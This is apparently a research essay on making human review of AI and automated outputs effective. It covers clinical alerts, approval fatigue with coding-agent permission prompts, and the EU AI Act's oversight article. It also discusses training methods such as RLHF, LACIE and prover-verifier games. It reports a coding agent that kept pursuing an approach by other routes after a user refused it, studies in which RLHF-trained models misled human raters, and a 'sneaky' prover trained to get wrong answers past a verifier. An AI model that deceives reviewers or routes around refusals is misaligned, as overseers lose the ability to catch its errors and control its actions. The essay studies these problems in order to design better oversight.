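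Every abandoned order counted as a success in the trial, so the 57% doesn't show whether clinicians distinguished patients who needed both drugs from those who didn't. The four delays suggest that some clinicians didn't. The alert's wording may have contributed. It included an instruction to phone the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, but the only instruction for anyone ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

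Milder stops can also cause errors. One of the London doctors described entering a batch of prescriptions and forgetting to press the override button on one. The doctor found out when a colleague asked why nobody had prescribed the patient's potassium.

### Written reasons for antibiotics

Asking doctors to justify a prescription slows them down without blocking the prescription. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this in a randomised trial at 47 primary care practices, for antibiotics ordered for coughs, colds and similar infections that antibiotics don't help. The systematic review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes the prompt used in the pilot. A doctor who ordered an antibiotic saw a summary of the guidelines and a box for a written justification, which would go into the patient's record for other clinicians to read. If the doctor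 left the box empty, the record would show that no justification was given. Cancelling the antibiotic required no explanation.

The main trial also tested two other methods. One suggested alternative treatments, and the other sent doctors emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* gives these rates of inappropriate prescribing for the two methods that worked:

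| Group | Before | During the trial | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11 |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18 |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16 |

The justification box therefore reduced inappropriate prescribing by about seven percentage points beyond the improvement in the control group. Whatever caused that improvement had a large effect. In the pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016), inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but none of the three methods was significantly related to the fall. All the doctors had taken an educational course and knew about the study, and either might have been enough to cause it.

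Effort does not explain these results well. Typing a sentence takes perhaps twenty seconds, and a doctor who avoids it by not prescribing has to explain the decision to a disappointed patient, which surely takes longer. Doctors were probably deterred more by the prospect of colleagues reading the sentence than by the typing. The emails worked nearly as well, though they added no step to prescribing.

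The effect of the emails also lasted better. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that in the year after the trial ended, inappropriate prescribing in the practices that had used the methods rose relative to the control practices, where it fell from 14% to 12%. A doctor who prescribes less only because of a prompt in the records system has no reason to continue once it is removed. The researchers suggest in USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* that the emails' effect may have persisted because it had never depended on such a prompt.

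Still, the antibiotic justification prompt had a better outcome than the warfarin block, and the two cases differ in ways that designers can use. The prompt appeared only for diagnoses where the guidelines were nearly always right, and its designers suppressed it for patients with certain chronic diseases. A doctor with a good reason to override the prompt could write it down and continue immediately, but had to make a phone call to override the warfarin block.

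### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing adds a step before acceptance to make the reviewer think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. Some gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait while the AI appeared to process an image of the meal, and others saw its advice only if they asked for it. People in these groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw its suggestions and explanations straight away.

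The gains were larger, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists measure with a questionnaire. Perhaps the others completed the steps without thinking much about them. People also gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its design by user ratings would drop the steps that reduce overreliance.

When reviewers accept fewer wrong AI outputs, they may only have become more suspicious of all outputs, right or wrong. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read x-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed themselves.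 Answering first did not slow them down, which removes one common objection to requiring it. But on this evidence, it did more to make them resist the AI's advice than to help them judge it.

Answering first is also impractical for some outputs, because a doctor who had already written a reply would have no use for the AI's draft. A lighter step might keep most of the benefit. The system could show the parent's message and ask the doctor to name the most urgent possibility in a few words before opening the draft about stomach viruses. A doctor who had just typed "diabetes?" would find it hard to send a draft that never mentioned it. Unlike a timed delay, this step has the doctor do part of the checking.

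### Approval prompts for coding agents

Coding agents now generate far more approval requests than hospital computers do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 commercial agent systems and found that, as of April 2026, 15 asked users to approve individual actions as the agent worked. A single request to reorganise code can produce dozens of approval prompts.

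Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since most commands are harmless, those rates don't show how carefully users read the prompts, so Anthropic ran a test. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session, one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and the command would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

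Testers refused about 17% of prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes this drop to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many similar ones. That is likely, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. As a second check, the testers would have caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

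A person's refusal is also weak evidence that a command is dangerous. Users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were only about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. In an earlier test on real actions, the automatic check blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands and 83% of dangerous ones, so it was about 200 times as likely to block a dangerous command, though the test included only 52 of them. At these rates, if one command in a thousand is dangerous, about 0.5% of the commands people refuse would be dangerous, compared with 17% of those the automatic check blocks.

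Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to care what happened to the code because it was not their own. Anthropic's data from real sessions are consistent with the test results, but users choose which mode to work in. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

In the data, users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Many of the rejected plans probably prompted requests for a better plan rather than contained a dangerous error that the user caught. Still, these users evidently don't approve everything by reflex. Plans come up rarely, describe the work in terms of what the user wanted, and are easy to change because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

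Developers describe their own behaviour more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which combines 18 interviews with a survey, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected ones (63.6%). One interviewee sometimes turned the prompts off and complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

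The easiest option is to turn permission checks off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin that way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what they needed to know (some reports had both problems). Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe weaknesses or possible attacks. People also don't usually report uneventful sessions, so the figures don't measure how often approval fails.

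The 31 uninformative prompts show that fatigue is only part of the problem. A prompt to approve "python3 setup.py" may look routine, but what the command does depends entirely on the contents of that file. A user who read every word of the prompt would still have to guess what the command does, so slowing them down with a hard stop or a required reason wouldn't help.

Having users write the rules in advance also doesn't seem to help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to decide during the day, and they approved most of the actions that went too far.

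### Undoing instead of approving

Permission prompts make users decide before they can see what a command does. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that moves most decisions to the end. The agent works on what looks like the user's disk, but the system holds back every change until the user reviews a list of the files added, altered or deleted. The user then commits or discards the changes. Reading a password can't be undone, so the system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

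Rejection then takes very little effort, since abandoning the session leaves the disk as it was. It is also more credible, because the user can point to a deleted file instead of a suspicious-looking command. Agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tests. In the other three, the damage remained on the list for the user to reject. A tired user might not notice it there, since a long list at the end of a session brings back the problem of the 900-line change. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

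A refusal also has to stop what the reviewer meant to stop. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests while an agent was fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking but continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Designers want an agent to look for a safer method after a refusal. But if it looks for another way to do what the user objected to, the user may have to refuse a dozen times, even if each refusal takes only one click. The study recommends separate ways to refuse one action ("don't read this file") and a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

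### Who has to give the reason

Requiring people to give a reason for a choice discourages them from making it. In the antibiotic trial, doctors had to give a reason when they went against the guidelines, and most of those decisions were wrong. But requiring a reason for rejecting an AI draft would discourage doctors from rejecting bad drafts, and an employer who penalises overrides would discourage them further.

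*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that made accepting the machine's recommendation easier than overriding it. The alert appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with kidney disease and high blood pressure, and it came with orders for a drug and a blood test already ticked. Doctors had to pick a reason from a list to override the alert, but not to accept it or choose "remind me next visit". They still overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts and put off another 14.6%, sometimes at repeated visits.

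The required reasons varied greatly in quality. One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had once caused the patient dangerous swelling. Any colleague could confirm this from the chart. Another wrote "x". Accepting a recommendation required no reason, and doctors seem to have signed four drug orders by mistake. One of these mistakes was discovered when a patient asked about a medicine on their list that they had never taken.

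Even so, doctors who saw the alert took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the group that didn't see it, often by placing the order themselves later. An override in this study often meant "not now", so the override rate understated the alert's influence.

Organisations have an understandable reason to make reviewers explain rejections rather than acceptances, which is that it takes less time. The doctor from the first example rejects nine drafts in every hundred, so writing a one-minute reason for each rejection takes nine minutes, while writing one for each acceptance takes 91. But having to explain rejections discourages the doctor from stopping errors. Duolingo put the effort on accepting instead when it told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw something suspicious in the video.

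A hospital could ask doctors to give a reason for accepting a draft only when the draft is among the riskiest. Doing this for a fifth of drafts would take at most 20 minutes per hundred drafts. The question should be specific enough that the doctor has to look to answer it, such as which chart entry supports the dose, because doctors will soon answer anything more general with a stock phrase.

Rejections still need reasons if anyone else is to believe them, but this need not make rejecting much harder, because the doctor can give the reason after the rejection takes effect. One click could discard the draft, and a second, optional click could mark the sentence that was wrong. The hospital could then ask for a fuller explanation of a random tenth of rejections, at a quieter time of day. The doctor who rejects nine drafts in a hundred would write about one explanation for every hundred drafts.

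## The case that incentives and authority matter more than the output

Confidence ratings, shortlists, linked evidence and smaller pull requests all rely on a reviewer who looks for errors and acts on them. Sceptics doubt that reviewers will do either. As models improve, errors become rare, and a sensible reviewer stops looking for them however well the output is laid out. A reviewer who does find an error may still approve the output if they expect trouble for rejecting it or think rejection won't change anything. If the sceptics are right, a hospital should address its doctors' workload, incentives and authority before it redesigns its AI drafts.

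### When a full check stops paying

Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers makes the argument about rare errors easy to follow because it counted both checks and missed errors in minutes. Each brief reported the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The reviewer, a copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Each lookup took 3 minutes, so a full check took 27. A wrong figure that reached the client counted as a loss of 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only when the error rate was above 4.5%.

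In one part of the experiment, Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate:

| Error rate | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a full check | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 minutes | 27 minutes | Three in four checked nothing |
| 5% | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 54% checked every line |
| 10% | 60 minutes | 27 minutes | All checked every line |

Almost all the reviewers (96%) made either nine lookups or none, so a more accurate model can lead to more errors reaching clients. Suppose the error rate of the model that drafts the briefs is 5%. A reviewer who minimizes the company's expected loss of time then checks every line, which in this experiment exposed every planted error, so the client receives no wrong figures. If the error rate falls to 4%, the reviewer stops checking, and 4% of briefs go out with errors. The company still gains by its own measure, because it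 loses 24 minutes per brief instead of 27.

Reviewers could have done better with a single lookup, which caught 32% of the planted errors because reviewers were fairly good at guessing which line to open. At that rate, a lookup is worth the 3 minutes it takes if the error rate is above about 1.6%. However, the 32% comes from only 25 briefs, and reviewers almost never chose to do just one lookup.

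Stopping review is the right decision when errors are rare. The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo had to plant every error. About 67 clean briefs give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.5%, so the company could have skipped the review. When Lijo told the reviewers nothing about the drafter, they checked every line of 20 briefs and corrected nothing. Drafting with a small model and reviewing this way cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

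The harm comes when reviewers underestimate the error rate. In the planted-error test, where 30% of briefs were wrong and Lijo told the reviewers 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing. By the time values set in the experiment, they saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. A warning hardly helped. When Lijo told another group to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, 26 of 40 reviewers called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing. Wrong figures got through in 17.5% of that group's briefs, compared with 22.5% without the warning.

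These reviewers corrected every error whose evidence they opened, which weakens the case for giving reviewers better evidence. But they were AI models following written prices, and people may be more or less conscientious.

### People and rare targets

Psychologists have spent two decades studying how people respond to rarity, mostly by asking them to find a target in a cluttered picture. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

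Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other objects. The true shift may be smaller, since the less precise studies found the largest effects. The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing there. Doctors seldom get feedback that quickly, but Caruso and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists and airport security officers showed the same pattern as novices.

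A fall in suspicion is partly reasonable, and signal detection theory can show how much of it is. A reviewer should reject a draft when what they have noticed is more than β times as likely in a wrong draft as in a right one, where

β = (1 − q) ÷ q × k ÷ (L − k)

For the doctor who loses 120 minutes to an error that escapes (L) and 20 minutes to a rejection (k), β is 0.2 if half of all drafts are wrong, so a faint doubt is enough to justify rejection. If one in a hundred is wrong, β is 19.8, and the doctor should reject only on strong evidence. With a discrimination score (d′) of 2, somewhat better than Duolingo's proctors managed, the doctor's best policy catches 96% of errors when half the drafts are wrong and 31% when one in a hundred is. Even a careful doctor who weighs the lost time perfectly would therefore miss more than two thirds of errors when they are this rare.

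Rewards help, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that distributing rewards unequally helped people find rare targets, but rarity affected performance more than reward did. Wolfe's group tried seven other remedies, including slower responses and a second person working on the same search. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms.

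The evidence is mixed on whether adding extra targets, such as planted errors, helps keep reviewers alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that probe trials reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers detected cancers no better with inserted targets than when two people screened each image. A planted error also harms nobody, so a calculating reviewer has a reason to look for one only if somebody records whether reviewers catch it.

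### Blame and futility

A reviewer who has found an error still has to decide whether to refuse the output. Let p be the chance, in the reviewer's own opinion, that the output is wrong. Refusing it takes k minutes. If the refusal turns out to be unjustified, the reviewer suffers blame that they would give b minutes to avoid. Stopping a wrong output is worth g minutes to them personally, but their refusal takes effect only with probability t. Refusing is then worthwhile when

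p × t × g > k + (1 − p) × b

The doctor in the earlier example feels a tenth of the 120-minute loss (so g is 12) and needs 2 minutes to refuse. The 17% threshold assumed that refusals always take effect and that nobody blames the doctor for a mistaken one. If the doctor minds the blame for a mistaken refusal as much as losing an hour, the threshold rises to 86%. If a manager lets only one refusal in ten stand, refusing isn't worth the 2 minutes even when the doctor is certain the output is wrong.

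The format of an AI's output can partly make up for a culture of blame. Good evidence can take a doctor from 60% sure to 95% sure, and a reason that colleagues can check gives the doctor some protection afterwards. But format can't help someone whose refusals have no effect, like the developer whose coding agent responded to each refusal by trying another route.

### Green's critique of human oversight

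Governments often require a person to approve what an algorithm recommends. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that people can't provide the protection these policies promise, and that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and shifting blame for the algorithms' errors to front-line staff.

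Green's main example of misplaced blame is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green reasonably holds the people who bought and sold it more responsible than the people who used it.

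The case supports only part of the sceptics' argument. The officers got into trouble for following the machine, which ought to make their colleagues readier to overrule it. The case shows who was blamed after a mistake, but not whether fear of blame had ever stopped an officer from speaking up. Mosier's study of pilots comes closer to testing that. The pilots checked the automation more when they felt accountable for how they used it.

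Green's evidence also counts against the idea that reviewers just need more authority. American judges have full authority to depart from the risk scores that some courts use, and they regularly do. According to the studies Green cites, they mostly do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. More authority may therefore lead to more overrides without making them better. However, a departure from the score isn't necessarily a mistake, because the score leaves out things that a judge has to consider.

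Courts' reasoning about risk scores can be circular. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it mustn't change any decisions.

Green would move the main decision earlier. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then win public approval. The public could then refuse the whole system while refusing still makes a difference. Green does consider one design technique promising, which is having people answer before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But the proposal rests on the view that no design will enable officials to reliably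 check systems that predict better than they do.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

Evidence from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool puts a child's risk of removal from home in the top three bands, it labels the case a mandatory investigation. Workers need a supervisor's approval to drop such a case.

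During the tool's first year or so, a software fault corrupted some of the data used to calculate the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The fault had in effect introduced errors into real work, which nobody could ethically have done as an experiment.

Workers dropped 43% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory instead of investigating them, even though each override required a supervisor's signature. That rate is high for people who are said to defer to machines. But they also dropped 34% of all labelled cases, so a wrong label was only about 1.3 times as likely to be overridden as the average one.

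Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. These decisions appear to have been good, since social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The supervisor's signature doesn't fit the rest of the data as an explanation for the difference. Workers needed no approval to investigate a case with a low score, but they also needed no signature to drop a case in the lower bands, and they showed little sign of correcting overestimated scores there. They clearly corrected such scores only in the highest band. Perhaps workers worry more about ignoring a child in danger than about visiting a family that turns out to be fine.

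De-Arteaga and colleagues credit two conditions for the workers' success. Workers could still open the county's original records, where the information was correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The first condition supports giving reviewers evidence they can check, and the second suggests that staff who have never worked without the tool may do worse. Because the study was retrospective, it can't show how much either condition mattered. The wrong scores were also ones the software had miscalculated, which are easier to detect from the records than correctly calculated scores that predict badly.

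### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers to supply systems the Act classes as high-risk in a form that lets human overseers interpret the output, stop the system safely, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

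An override button satisfies the sceptics only if reviewers have enough incentive to press it. The awareness duty looks even weaker, because Lijo's reviewers knew the drafter's record was unverified and most of them still checked nothing. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an AI company with the staff and tools for oversight may still not carry it out, in order to save money.

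Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

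### The reply from cheaper checks

Those who favour better outputs can accept the sceptics' arithmetic and change only the time a lookup takes. Suppose Lijo's briefs linked each figure to its line in the accounts, so that a lookup took one minute instead of three. A full check would then take nine minutes, and would save time on average if the drafting model were wrong more than 1.5% of the time (9 ÷ 600). If the model is wrong 3% of the time, a reviewer facing three-minute lookups skips the full check and loses an average of 18 minutes per brief to errors. With one-minute lookups, a reviewer with the same pay, authority and character spends nine minutes checking everything and stops all the errors, on the experiment's assumption that a full check never misses.

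Faster checks also lower the worst-case rate of escaped errors. A reviewer who knows the error rate and chooses between a full check and none will let errors through in at most 4.5% of briefs when each lookup takes three minutes, and at most 1.5% when it takes one. Lijo predicts that easier checking will reduce the number of escaped errors but hasn't tested this. The benefit may fade as reviewers get faster on their own, as seems to have happened with DeepMind's fact-checkers.

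This reply will eventually stop working as models improve. At an error rate of 0.1%, a full check saves only 36 seconds on average, or four seconds per lookup, and a person probably couldn't read and compare a figure much faster than that. The system then has to tell reviewers which briefs to check. Suppose ten briefs in a thousand are wrong, and the system marks a hundred as doubtful, including five of the wrong ones. If its confidence scores follow bell curves, this would require an AUC of about 0.82, which is within the usual range for factual questions. With three-minute lookups, checking all thousand briefs would take 27,000 minutes and save 6,000. Checking only the marked hundred would take 2,700 minutes and save 3,000, a narrow gain, and would miss the other five wrong briefs.

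The doctor who should catch only 31% of rare errors can also do better with a better draft. This table gives the best policy in four situations:

| Share of drafts wrong | Extra time to reject | Discrimination (d′) | Wrong drafts rejected | Right drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 2 | 96% | 42% |
| 1% | 20 minutes | 2 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 2 minutes | 2 | 77% | 10% |
| 1% | 20 minutes | 3 | 69% | 0.6% |

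Reducing the effort of rejecting a draft more than doubles the share of errors that the doctor should catch, but it makes rejections less credible, because about 93% of the rejected drafts would be fine. Making errors easier to recognise raises that share nearly as much, with hardly any false alarms. So the output's design matters even when errors are rare, at least for reviewers who still read what they approve.

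The sceptics' point about futility still stands. In the maze experiments, highlighting the path did more than raising the pay fifty-fold, but under conditions that sceptics say are missing at work: one maze in five had a wrong answer, nobody blamed participants for disagreeing, and every disagreement counted.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would vary the output and the consequences of refusing it at the same time. Half the doctors would get plain drafts, and half would get drafts with the chart entry beside each claim. Within each half, some would work under strict rules, where they must defend every refusal to a senior colleague who can send the draft anyway. The others would have protection, so that their refusals take effect and nobody questions them. With invented numbers, the share of wrong drafts that doctors reject might look like this:

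| Rules and format | If checking is too slow | If doctors fear refusing or find it futile | If both problems must be solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, plain draft | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Strict, chart entries | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| Protected, plain draft | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Protected, chart entries | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The researchers should also find out what the doctors noticed. After each session, they could show the doctors a sample of right and wrong drafts and ask in confidence which, if any, they had doubted. A doctor who approved a wrong draft without doubting it needed a better draft or a stronger reason to check it. A doctor who noticed the error but approved the draft anyway needed the authority to reject it or protection from the consequences of doing so. Asking afterwards is better because doctors who expect the question will read more carefully.

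If 3% of drafts are wrong and judgements are independent, the experiment needs about 15,900 drafts to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern in the last column. At two minutes per draft, that is a little over five hours for each of 100 doctors. Repeating the experiment with 10% of drafts wrong would take another 4,800 drafts and would test the argument about rare errors. If the chart entries help at the 10% error rate but not at 3%, and the software's records show that doctors never looked at them at the lower rate, then the sceptics are right that good design fails when errors are rare.

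## How models could be trained to be easy to reject when wrong

Hospitals and software companies can add evidence or confidence ratings to a finished model's outputs. Developers could also train the model itself to make its errors easy for reviewers to notice, but the usual way of training on human judgement, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards approval instead. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score higher. This means a wrong answer that raters approve is rewarded as much as a right one.

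If q is again the share of wrong outputs, and raters reject a share H of the wrong ones and F of the right ones, then

approval rate = (1 − q) × (1 − F) + q × (1 − H)

Training can raise the approval rate by making errors rarer, as developers intend, or by making them harder to catch. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and raters reject half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. They approve 82% of answers. Halving the number of errors raises approval to 86%, while halving the share of errors that raters catch raises it to 87%. With these invented numbers, a model rewarded for approval gets slightly more reward for hiding errors than for reducing them.

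### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

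| Task | Rise in approval | Rise in the share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 24.1 points (41.0% to 65.1%) |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 23.5 points (46.7% to 70.2%) |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

This now looks like a less natural example of RLHF going wrong than it did, though other researchers have often cited it as one. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, checked the code and found that the model had seen only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that average about 5,000, so for most questions it could only guess. The reward model had not seen the story at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When they gave both models the full story and used a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward during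 training.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They also changed several things at once. When they removed the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell sharply, but they did not see the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell. For the programming task, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. Wen's group replied that many companies shorten texts in training, and that real raters don't have time to read long documents either.

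That reply is reasonable but limited. The experiment is decent evidence of what happens when raters lack the information they need to catch an error, but poor evidence of how much RLHF misleads people in general. Chandna's group doesn't dispute the general risk, and notes that training on users' feedback has caused this kind of problem in real products. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF raised both satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language, including unverified claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which flaws in people's preferences carry over into a model's behaviour.

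Developers can avoid rewarding approved errors if they know which answers are right. The methods below mostly depend on that.

### LACIE's simulated listener

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model to sound confident only when it is right. One model, the speaker, wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Software then deleted the answer from each response, and a second model, the listener, judged from the remaining text whether to accept the answer. The listener therefore had to rely on how confident the speaker sounded.

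The researchers knew the right answers, so they could rank the responses to each question:

| Speaker's answer | Listener's decision | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Joint best |
| Wrong | Reject | Joint best |
| Right | Reject | Middle |
| Wrong | Accept | Worst |

They turned the rankings into about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and adjusted the speaker to make the better response in each pair more likely. When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from a Coolio song, the original model confidently named the wrong film. The trained model answered that it was a Batman film but added that it was "not too sure". This answer was also wrong (the film was *Dangerous Minds*), but the hedge gives the reader some warning.

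Five people then judged each version's answers to 100 questions, presented as a teammate's answers in a trivia game. The researchers left out questions whose answers the judges already knew. The counts below come from the study, except the number of wrong answers rejected, which follows from the totals.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
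| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Share of wrong answers rejected (H) | 24% | 59% |
| Share of right answers rejected (F) | 16% | 19% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.27 | 1.10 |

This is the pattern a designer wants. People caught far more errors and rejected only one more right answer, so they went from being 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to 3.1 times as likely.

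However, much of the gain may come from the model declining to answer. In a separate automatic test, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 0.8% to 25%. If it declined equally often in the human test, about 20 of the 24 wrong answers that people rejected were some form of "I don't know", which takes no skill to reject. The model did choose sensible questions to decline, since the original version did much worse on those.

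Including the listener in training made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart than rewarding correctness alone did. The listener's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.74 after LACIE, compared with 0.58 after training that rewarded only correctness and 0.54 for the original model.

Still, LACIE gives reviewers no better grounds for objecting than "it didn't sound sure", which a colleague can't check. To train a model to make its reasoning checkable, the listener has to examine that reasoning.

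### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained such a checker at OpenAI. A large model, the prover, wrote step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. In the main runs, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The verifier stood in for a person who couldn't solve the problem but might follow a clear solution.

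The prover played two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role its task was to give a right solution that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role a wrong one that the verifier accepted. The reward depended on the role:

| Verifier's score for the solution | Role | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Helpful | Gains points | Loses points |
| Above average | Sneaky | Loses points | Gains points |
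| Average or below | Either | −1 | −1 |

The more convincing an above-average solution was, the more points it gained or lost.

In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, and then trained the prover against that verifier. Both models started each round from their original state, so only the growing collection of solutions carried over. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to get wrong solutions past the verifier.

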